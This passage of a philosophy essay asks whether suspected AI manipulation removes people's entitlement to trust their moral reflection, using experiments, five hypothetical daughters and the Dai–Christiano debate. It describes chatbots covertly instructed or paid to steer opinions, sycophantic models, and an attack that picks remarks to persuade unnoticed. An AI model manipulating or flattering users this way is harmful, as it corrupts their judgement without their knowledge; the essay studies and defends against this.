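Moral questions have no agreed answers to score against, so none of these experiments shows whether the AI made people's judgements better or worse. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, adapted a test made up of puzzles that do have correct answers. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

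Across three experiments, 1,372 people solved seven such puzzles, and most of them could consult a chatbot. The researchers secretly made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a confident explanation either way. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 46 per cent right. Those who had it got 71 per cent right when its answer was correct and 32 per cent right when its answer was wrong.

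People consulted the chatbot on about half the puzzles, and when it was wrong they followed it about 80 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". But the 80 per cent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of anyway, and many would have given them without its help. The drop in accuracy from 46 to 32 per cent is a better measure of the harm.

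In the third experiment, the researchers paid some people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. This raised the share of the chatbot's wrong answers they rejected from 20 to 42 per cent, but they still followed most of them. Paying people and giving them feedback in this way would also be hard with moral questions.

### Does fluent text slip past people's guard?

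The psychologist Dan Sperber and his colleagues hold that people check what others tell them for signs of trouble, such as hesitation, inconsistency or a hidden motive. They call this *epistemic vigilance*. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, suggests that chatbots show few of these signs. A person who explains something difficult fluently has usually thought about it, but a language model writes just as fluently when it is wrong. It is also friendly without effort and has no apparent motive. Because these features are real rather than faked, checking for deception doesn't reveal a problem. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, add that people may respond to fluent text as though a mind had produced it, even when they know a machine did.

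Maynard thinks the apparent success of AI persuasion needs explaining, because mass persuasion by propaganda or advertising mostly fails. He cites a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, who tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people and found that AI-generated messages changed their attitudes.

The hypothesis fits some of the results. In the studies by Landes and colleagues, people accepted advice unless it contained something plainly absurd. But they accepted the same text just as readily when they thought a philosopher had written it, so this may be how people treat advice in general. Maynard also speculates that sophisticated thinkers might be more vulnerable. But in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers, and people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow them. That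 experiment used puzzles, and moral conversation may differ in this respect. A direct test would have to vary a text's fluency while keeping its argument the same.

### When the influence helps

AI can also correct people's mistaken beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in 2024 that short conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent on average, and that the effect had not significantly faded two months later. Shaw and Nave's chatbot also helped people when its answers were correct. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) review the dangers AI poses to human thinking but conclude that it could also greatly improve how people form beliefs, though not by default.

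In the successful cases, researchers could check the answers independently. The closest result in ethics comes from a 2025 study, cited by Landes and colleagues, in which people rated a language model's moral advice as more thoughtful and more correct than an expert ethicist's. The raters could assess the advice only by their own moral judgement, so their ratings don't show that the advice would improve that judgement.

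AI can also influence people by agreeing with them. The Transmitter describes experiments on *sycophantic* models, which flatter users and endorse what they already think. People trusted these models more and often called them "objective" or "fair", even when the models only repeated the users' own views. The users might have become less willing to reconsider their views, but an experimenter who looked only for changed verdicts would miss this influence.

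### Do people notice?

Participants in Teng and colleagues' study found the persuasive chatbot and the small-talk chatbot equally likeable and convincing, so the researchers concluded that participants were unaware of the manipulation. But someone can notice that a chatbot is trying to change her mind and still like it. The study needed to ask people directly what they thought the chatbot was doing.

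The writing experiments provide better evidence because the researchers asked participants about the assistant's bias and its influence on them. Most were unaware of both, and Science News Explores reports that about three-quarters called the assistant's suggestions balanced.

In their third study, Landes and colleagues asked people whether they would have given the same answer whatever AdviceAI recommended. People given good reasons or a bare recommendation had moved towards the selfish option, and people given nonsense had moved away from it, but all three groups answered this question in much the same way. People who read good reasons said they had rethought their answer more than the others did, although their answers had moved no further than those of people who read only a recommendation.

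People also can't reliably detect their errors by how confident they feel. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with access to the chatbot were more confident than people without it (77 against 65 on a 100-point scale), although about half its answers were wrong. Their confidence did not significantly decline when the chatbot gave more wrong answers. In the third experiment, however, people were somewhat more likely to be right about the puzzles they felt surer of.

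A person who reflects on whether she may still trust her moral judgement, and finds no sign of influence, has learned little about whether there was any. She would learn more by comparing her views with a record she made earlier. The researchers used this kind of comparison to find shifts that the participants had missed, although no one can tell from such a record whether a change was for the better.

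### Verdicts and habits of reflection

The man in the car park changed his mind by comparing his intuitions and asking where they came from. If a chatbot persuaded him that hitting the stranger was fine, a rating scale would record the change, but not whether he had stopped making such comparisons or started leaving them to the chatbot.

The experiments on moral judgement measure verdicts, given as ratings, slider positions or votes. Lyu and colleagues came closest to measuring something broader when they asked about policies that the chatbots hadn't discussed. Outside ethics, some evidence suggests that people can adopt an AI's way of judging as well as its answers. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had classified medical images with biased AI advice later made the same kind of error without it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional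 and social judgements*, people who saw a biased system's answers about whether groups of faces looked sad or happy became more biased themselves. But sorting pictures involves much less reflection than deciding what one owes an elderly father, so these effects may not carry over to moral judgement.

To measure effects on reflection, researchers could follow people who discuss moral questions with a chatbot for months, then give them unfamiliar dilemmas to think through alone. They could record which considerations people raise, whether they notice when two of their judgements conflict, and whether they ever give up a view they would rather keep. The moral experiments by Teng and Lyu and their colleagues followed people for only about two weeks after a single session. They also used GPT-4o and an early-2025 version of ByteDance's Doubao, and far more capable models have since replaced both.

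## Whether suspected AI manipulation removes the entitlement

A woman who talks to chatbots may suspect that they have changed some of her moral opinions without her noticing, and she can't tell which ones by how sure she feels. Entitlement theorists say she may trust her moral reflection until she has a reason not to, but it is less clear whether her suspicion is such a reason.

Manipulation here means influence that would produce a belief whether or not there were good reasons for it. A friend who points out an overlooked fact isn't manipulating anyone, since she would have had nothing to point out if the fact had been otherwise. A chatbot that would have argued just as well for the opposite conclusion if its operator had asked fits the definition, even if everything it says is true.

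### Five daughters

Five women each have a father who wants to keep living alone after two bad falls. Each has concluded that she ought to move him into a care home anyway.

- **Nora** hardly uses chatbots. She knows that AI systems could manipulate people, as anyone who reads a newspaper does, and nothing more.
- **Dana** talks to a chatbot every day, about her father among other things, and has read the experiments.
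- **Maya** has just learned that a chain of care homes paid her chatbot's operator to have it change users' minds on exactly this question.
- **Ruth** has talked over her moral problems with one chatbot since she was at school. Its developers trained it to praise whatever she said about safety and to pass over whatever she said about independence. She now gives independence almost no weight, and has never suspected why.
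- **Ines** reached her conclusion without any AI, and her judgement is sound. Her brother, who wants their father to stay in the house, shows her forged instructions and tells her that a writing assistant she uses at work has been steering her. She believes him.

All five may be right about their fathers. They differ in how far they may rely on the thinking that got them there.

### Trusting until there is evidence of tampering

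The simplest answer applies the usual condition about defeaters unchanged, so a person may trust her moral reflection until she has specific evidence that somebody has tampered with it. On this view Nora keeps her entitlement, because the mere possibility of bad influence doesn't count, since everyone's moral views were shaped partly by parents, teachers and novels that might have misled them.

Dana has read about experiments in which conversations like hers changed people's minds, so she should be somewhat less sure of her conclusion, but she doesn't have to give it up. In most of those experiments the researchers had set up the AI to push in a chosen direction, and she has no evidence that anyone did this to hers. Her information is closer to an error rate than to proof that her reasoning was impaired. Maya does have specific evidence of manipulation, so she can't go on relying on her conclusion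 as she did. Ines can't either. Her evidence is forged, but like the wife in *Gaslight* she has no way of knowing that, and misleading evidence can still defeat a warrant.

Ruth's case is a problem for this answer. She has no evidence of tampering, so on this answer she may trust her judgement as fully as Nora does. Perhaps she is doing as well as anyone could in her position. But a lack of evidence is reassuring only if tampering would probably have left some. A dry ceiling suggests that the pipe above it isn't leaking, because leaks leave stains. Skilful manipulation may leave no evidence, and most people in the writing experiments didn't notice that their assistant was biased.

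### When being convinced stops meaning much

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, argues that people could lose warrant without any sign that someone had targeted them. Drawing on computer science, it claims that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes, and that difficulties in training make it plausible that such systems won't be reliably truthful. It concludes that if highly persuasive AI-generated arguments become common, they will undercut our warrant for beliefs formed through argument in general.

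Suppose Nora meets equal numbers of arguments for true and false conclusions. Arguments for true conclusions convince her 60 per cent of the time, and arguments for false ones 20 per cent. Three-quarters of the arguments that convince her then have true conclusions (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75), so being convinced is a fair sign of truth. Now suppose machines write most of the arguments she meets, so well that both kinds convince her 90 per cent of the time. Only half of the arguments that convince her now have true conclusions. Being convinced is no longer evidence that a conclusion is true, even though she may be reasoning as carefully as before.

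The claim about truthfulness is especially plausible for ethics. A developer who wanted a model to be good at moral philosophy might ask philosophers to grade its arguments, but this would train the model to convince philosophers. A bad moral argument can go on convincing people indefinitely, unlike a bad computer program, which eventually crashes. Proof-checking software could verify that a conclusion follows from its premises, but it couldn't verify a premise such as "safety matters more than independence".

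On this view, Nora loses some of her entitlement even though nobody has manipulated her. The others also lose some entitlement to any view that an argument led them to. The general problem affects Ines least because she relied on nobody else's arguments, but the forgery still counts against her entitlement.

For now, the argument is mostly about the future. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) says that AI's ability to manipulate people is well within the human range today but warns that it could soon exceed it. People have always had to deal with preachers, lawyers and advertisers who argue for whatever they have reason to promote, and have learned to discount their claims. Nora can also give more weight to arguments she met before persuasive AI existed or worked out for herself.

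Using an argument to show that arguments deserve less trust is odd but, as with Foley's sceptic, not contradictory. If the conclusion is right, it also applies to the argument for it, so nobody can use that argument to become *certain* that arguments have lost their value. A reader who takes it seriously should become more cautious about all arguments, including this one.

### How far the damage spreads

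Maya's evidence concerns care homes, so it gives her no reason to doubt that torture is wrong, which she believed long before she had a chatbot. She may therefore lose the entitlement only for the questions that the manipulation affected. Similarly, evidence of hypoxia gives the pilot reason to doubt her arithmetic but not her reading of a gauge. If one corrupted conversation removed Maya's entitlement to trust any of her moral judgement, she would have none left to rely on in deciding what to do about it.

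It is hard to say which questions those are. The chatbot might have changed Maya's mind by exaggerating how often a fall kills someone of her father's age. That mistake affects few other questions, and she can correct it by looking up the figures. Or it might have got her to care less about what frail people want for themselves, which would also affect what she thinks about patients who refuse treatment, or about her aunt who won't give up driving. Lyu and colleagues estimated that a chatbot's arguments for moral rules influenced people's votes on policies it had never mentioned. So the affected questions include every one where Maya would rely on the belief or value that the chatbot changed, and she may not know which one that was.

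Dana can use her chat history to list the subjects she has discussed, and she has more reason to re-examine those than the rest. Nora has nothing to list. Ines loses her entitlement about her father but not, for example, about whether her brother should repay a loan. If Ruth ever finds out what happened to her, she won't be able to confine the damage to a list of subjects, because her training affected how she weighs considerations, and almost every moral question requires her to do that.

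### Whether the competence was damaged

Burge would consider the woman's competence before her evidence. If her moral competence is unreliable, or an outside intrusion has replaced it, she lacks the entitlement even if she never finds out.

This gives the most natural verdict on Ruth. If years of selective praise left her unable to respond to the value of independence, she already lacks the entitlement, and learning the truth would only reveal this to her. But parents also use praise and neglect to teach children to share their toys. Burge can't object to Ruth's training just because it came from outside, since every moral competence develops under outside influence. He has to say that her training made her judgment unreliable, and whether it did depends on how much independence matters. Someone who thinks safety is nearly always more important might think the chatbot taught her well.

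Maya's entitlement depends on whether the fault lay in her surroundings, as it does for Burge's brain in a vat, or in her own faculties. If the chatbot only gave her misleading claims, her moral competence may have been working perfectly, and she may have been entitled to her conclusion until she learned about the instructions. If the chatbot changed how she weighs things, she had lost the entitlement before she learned about them, though the two cases would probably feel the same to her.

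Ines's competence is undamaged, so her belief starts out warranted. The forged instructions override that warrant while she has reason to believe them, and when someone exposes the forgery, she regains it without having to do any new moral thinking. Nora and Dana are entitled if their competence is sound. Dana would like to know whether hers is, but Burge offers her no more help with that than he offered Anna and Beth.

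### Weighing the reasons oneself

A chatbot's motives might not matter if a user can see for herself that its reasons are good. Landes and colleagues distinguish deferring to an adviser from assessing the adviser's reasons for oneself. Most people who believe there are more than four phases of matter are deferring to a physicist and have never checked. But suppose a friend advises against buying an expensive downhill mountain bike because the buyer only wants to ride five flat, paved miles to work. The buyer doesn't need to trust the friend's taste in bicycles, because she can see that such a heavy bike would be slow and uncomfortable on that road.

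It stops being rational to defer to an adviser when there is good reason to doubt them, but the reasons they give can still be good, even if they are a liar or a fool. Landes and colleagues draw this conclusion even for language models, which they think have no concern for truth. When a reader changes her mind because of the reasons in a model's output, her own judgement of those reasons is what matters. They add that assessing reasons lets people develop their moral understanding, whereas philosophers have long suspected that someone who takes her moral views on another person's authority stops developing it.

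The care-home chain paid for the argument that a third fall might leave Maya's father lying on the floor overnight, but that doesn't make the argument any worse. She should give no weight to the chatbot's *recommendation*, but she can still ask whether the danger is real and whether it outweighs his wish to stay. Ines can assess her own reasons the same way. Dana should keep the conclusions she assessed and reconsider those she just accepted. She may find it hard to tell them apart, though, because in the experiments people who read good reasons reported more rethinking than others did, but their views had changed no more.

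One-sided advice can mislead even someone who weighs it carefully. Suppose there are ten considerations of equal weight, five on each side, and the chatbot mentions all five in favour of moving him and only one against. Everything it mentions is true and Maya weighs each item correctly, but she concludes that the considerations favour moving him five to one when they are evenly balanced. Knowing who paid for the advice helps her because it gives her a reason to look for what the chatbot left out.

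Someone may also have changed how a person weighs the reasons. Ruth's father wishes to stay at home, and this really does seem a small thing to her. If she is told to judge for herself, she will rely on the judgement that the chatbot shaped. Maya can respond to evidence that an adviser is dishonest by examining the reasons directly. She can't respond that way to evidence that her own judgement is faulty, just as the pilot can't dismiss the hypoxia warning by repeating her sum. Instructions to change Maya's mind might have worked through dishonest advice or by distorting her judgement, so she may have to deal with both.

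The table shows what each answer implies about the women's conclusions on moving their fathers.

| | Evidence of tampering | Persuasive AI undercuts argument | Only affected questions | Sound competence | Own weighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | Keeps it | Loses some, if an argument persuaded her | Keeps it | Keeps it if her judgement works | Keeps it |
| Dana | Keeps it, less surely | Loses some | In doubt, since she discussed her father | Depends on damage she can't see | Keeps it if she assessed the reasons |
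| Maya | Loses it | Loses it | Loses it, and on related questions | Loses it on learning of the instructions, if not before | Can recover it by weighing both sides |
| Ruth | Keeps it | Loses some | Keeps it until she finds out | Lacks it if her judgement is unreliable | Seems to keep it |
| Ines | Loses it | Loses it | Loses it | Has it, but the forgery overrides it | Keeps it if her reasons hold up |

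Nearly everyone agrees that Maya can't simply carry on as before. The answers differ on Nora, who is troubled only by the general argument about persuasive AI, on Ruth, whose mind is damaged though she has no evidence of it, and on Ines, who has misleading evidence that her mind is damaged. An answer based on evidence suits someone deciding what to do now, because evidence is all she has to go on. But it can't explain what is wrong with Ruth, while Burge's answer can.

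### How much confidence steering should cost

Suppose a woman's unsteered moral convictions are right 90 per cent of the time, while those that an AI system has steered are right 50 per cent of the time, like the toss of a coin. If she can't tell which are which, the chance that any one of them is right is a weighted average:

| Share of convictions steered | Calculation | Chance of being right |
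|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 90% |
| 20% | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 | 82% |
| 50% | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 | 70% |
| 80% | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 | 58% |

If she is right 82 per cent of the time, she can keep most of her opinions, though she might want to check her reasoning again before moving her father out of his home. At 58 per cent, she is doing only slightly better than chance.

The result also depends on whether she is steered towards truth or falsehood. If somebody deliberately steered 80 per cent of her convictions towards falsehoods, so that only 20 per cent of those were right, then 34 per cent of all her convictions would be right (0.18 from the unsteered ones plus 0.16 from the steered ones). A system that steered her towards the truth could leave her with more true beliefs than she began with. Suspecting that she has been steered should therefore lower her confidence only if she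 has some reason to think the steering made her judgement worse.

The experiments show how far instructed chatbots moved people's opinions, but nobody has measured what share of an ordinary user's convictions an AI has steered, or how many of those convictions are wrong.

The 90 per cent figure is even stranger, because it is exactly the sort of evidence that entitlement theorists say we lack. To find it, someone would need a track record like Alston's, and would have to use moral reflection to count the true convictions. While the woman could ignore the possibility of failure, as Moretti and Wright allow, she didn't need a figure. Once she has evidence of steering, she needs an initial estimate of her reliability that she can lower.

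If unsteered convictions are right only 60 per cent of the time, 20 per cent steering lowers her accuracy to 58 per cent and 80 per cent steering lowers it to 52. The drop is much smaller than with the earlier figures because her judgement was less reliable to begin with. If unsteered reflection were no better than chance, this kind of steering would not make it any less reliable. So anyone who worries that AI has corrupted her moral judgement already assumes that it was somewhat reliable before, and she can't use that worry to show that moral reflection was never trustworthy.

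She can therefore use the arithmetic to decide how much confidence to subtract, but not how much to start with. It also shows the value of sorting her convictions. If she can identify which twenty out of a hundred a chatbot steered, she can suspend judgement on those and go on holding the other eighty with 90 per cent confidence instead of 82.

### Dai and Christiano on corrupted reflection

Sorting convictions requires some way of recognising manipulation, and Wei Dai and Paul Christiano, who have both thought about AI for a long time, disagree about whether there is one. Dai is a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, AI safety and *metaphilosophy*, the study of what philosophy is and which ways of doing it lead to the truth. Christiano is an AI researcher. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) introduces him as head of the Alignment Research Center, the inventor of a widely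 used method of training models on human feedback, and a recent addition to OpenAI's board.

In an online exchange, Christiano suggested that people would have their own automated systems screen messages before they read them and warn them about the intended effect. He argued that an attacker has to predict how someone will react to a message in order to pick one that will mislead her, and an equally capable defender can make the same prediction. Senders might also have to put down deposits or accept legal liability, so that attacks would cost them something even if defenders caught only a few. He compared the problem to computer security and thought it might be too hard for civilisation to handle, though it didn't seem especially hard in principle.

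Dai described a subtler attack, in which an AI carries on what looks like a normal conversation about right and wrong, perhaps over a very long time, while choosing its words to persuade the listener of a particular moral theory. It may lead her into a philosophical mistake that neither she nor her own AI may be able to find unless one of them knows which kinds of reasoning are reliable in philosophy. Dai also saw a danger in filters that flag whatever seems out of character. Someone who had honestly changed his mind would look like the victim of an attack, and his friends' filters might cut him off. People's moral views would then develop in whatever direction the filters predicted.

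Christiano answered with a simple model of the attack. The attacker's AI generates several remarks that a person might naturally make and sends the one that best supports its conclusion. If each remark has an even chance of favouring that conclusion and the AI generates five, at least one will favour it about 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). In an honest conversation, ten remarks in a row would favour that conclusion only about once in a thousand times, so a defender who sees this happen has good reason to be suspicious.

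But this works only because each honest remark is assumed to have an even chance of favouring the conclusion. If the conclusion is true, honest remarks might favour it nine times out of ten, and then ten in a row would turn up in about a third of honest conversations (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). To know how suspicious to be, the defender needs some idea of where good reflection would lead, which is what the listener was trying to find out. Christiano recognised that the defender, unlike the attacker, hasn't seen the discarded remarks. He thought this could matter only where the right conclusion depends on things that other people know and the listener and her AI don't, or where she wants to defer to a process that involves other people. He also accepted that nobody has defined the ideal deliberation that manipulation would depart from.

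He preferred to put off most moral deliberation until after the most dangerous period of AI development, and not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good in the meantime. He worried that people would keep arguing on the internet instead. Some moral questions also can't wait, such as what to do about a father who has fallen twice.

Dai has not become more hopeful since. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he writes that defending people against AI manipulation may require solving metaphilosophy, which could take several decades, and that without a long pause in AI development there may not be time. Elsewhere he says that we need an answer to how people ought to deliberate about values that is so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing with it. In a 2026 interview with Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought, he discussed how worried people should be about superpersuasion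 and whether AI's philosophical competence will inevitably lag dangerously behind its ability in coding, mathematics and science. These questions are related, because an AI that was superb at persuasion but mediocre at philosophy would be the kind of system that *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* warns about.

Entitlement theorists may think Dai is asking for an impossible theory, one that certifies our reflection before we rely on it. People would have to judge any such theory with the reflection they have now, and many would probably judge it by whether it agreed with what they already thought. Universal agreement wouldn't show that the theory was correct, since a sufficiently persuasive AI could produce that too. Still, Dai has found a gap in entitlement, because Wright's conditions don't help a person recognise a sufficient reason for doubt when somebody capable is trying to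 hide it from her.

### What a doubter can check for herself

Dana and Maya can decide about their fathers without first solving metaphilosophy. Each can do some checks with her own mind and a few old papers, although every check relies on some assumption.

Maya can compare her current view with an earlier record. Suppose she finds a letter she wrote to her aunt before she ever used the chatbot, saying she would rather her father had two good years at home than five safe ones somewhere he hated. She now knows that her view has changed, and can ask why. If the reason was his second fall, which happened after the letter, the change may be reasonable. If nothing happened in between except her conversations with the chatbot, she has more reason to suspect them. A letter that gives reasons is more useful than one that states only a conclusion, because she can see which consideration now matters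 less to her.

This check works only if the letter is genuine, she understands it as she meant it then, and her earlier judgement deserves some trust. She may have been less thoughtful when she wrote it, or under some other influence, such as a father who made her feel guilty. The letter lets her compare her earlier and current views, but it doesn't show which is better.

*Reconsidering without the AI.* Maya could leave the subject alone for a few weeks, then write down what matters about her father's situation before reaching a conclusion. Starting from the facts is better than asking whether she still agrees with her earlier conclusion, since she would probably just remember agreeing with it. Some of the facts she remembers may have come from the chatbot, so she should ask the doctor about the risk of another fall. She would also be assuming that the influence fades when the conversations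 stop, but in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, much of the effect remained two weeks after a single session. If she reaches the same conclusion again, that may mean that her reasons are good, or only that the influence has lasted.

*Looking for the other side* suits Maya's problem best, because a paid advocate will have left things out. She can ask her father what he would lose by moving, talk to someone who decided to leave a parent at home, and write the best case she can for his staying. She could also ask another AI system for that case, but then she may end up comparing how well two systems argue. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* warns that such systems could intensify motivated reasoning. Someone who wants to keep her conclusion could ask for objections, then for replies to them, and stop as soon as she felt comfortable. Asking friends helps less if they all use the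 same chatbot. Maya still has to judge which side is stronger, so this check can correct a biased selection of reasons much more easily than a biased way of weighing them.

The checks are more useful together because they fail in different ways. If Maya's old letter, her fresh list and her father's account all support letting him stay, she has good reason to give up the chatbot's conclusion. If all three support moving him, she may hold that view again for her own reasons, even if someone paid to have it suggested to her. Either way, she has gained some justification by relying on abilities that the evidence about her chatbot gave her no reason to doubt.

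Ines can use the same checks, and they would probably restore her confidence. But she would do better to start by asking where her brother got the document and whether anyone else can confirm it. If she looks only for flaws in her moral thinking, she is examining only what the forgery led her to doubt.

All this would help Ruth least. She has no letter from before the chatbot, a few weeks away from it won't undo years of training, and the case for her father's independence would seem weak to her however well someone put it. A judgement that the training missed might help. If she imagines her children moving her out of her own house against her will, she may find that she minds very much. That would conflict with her judgement about her father and give her a reason to ask why his wishes seemed to count for so little. She can begin correcting herself from there, provided she still has at least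 one such judgement and something prompts her to look for it.
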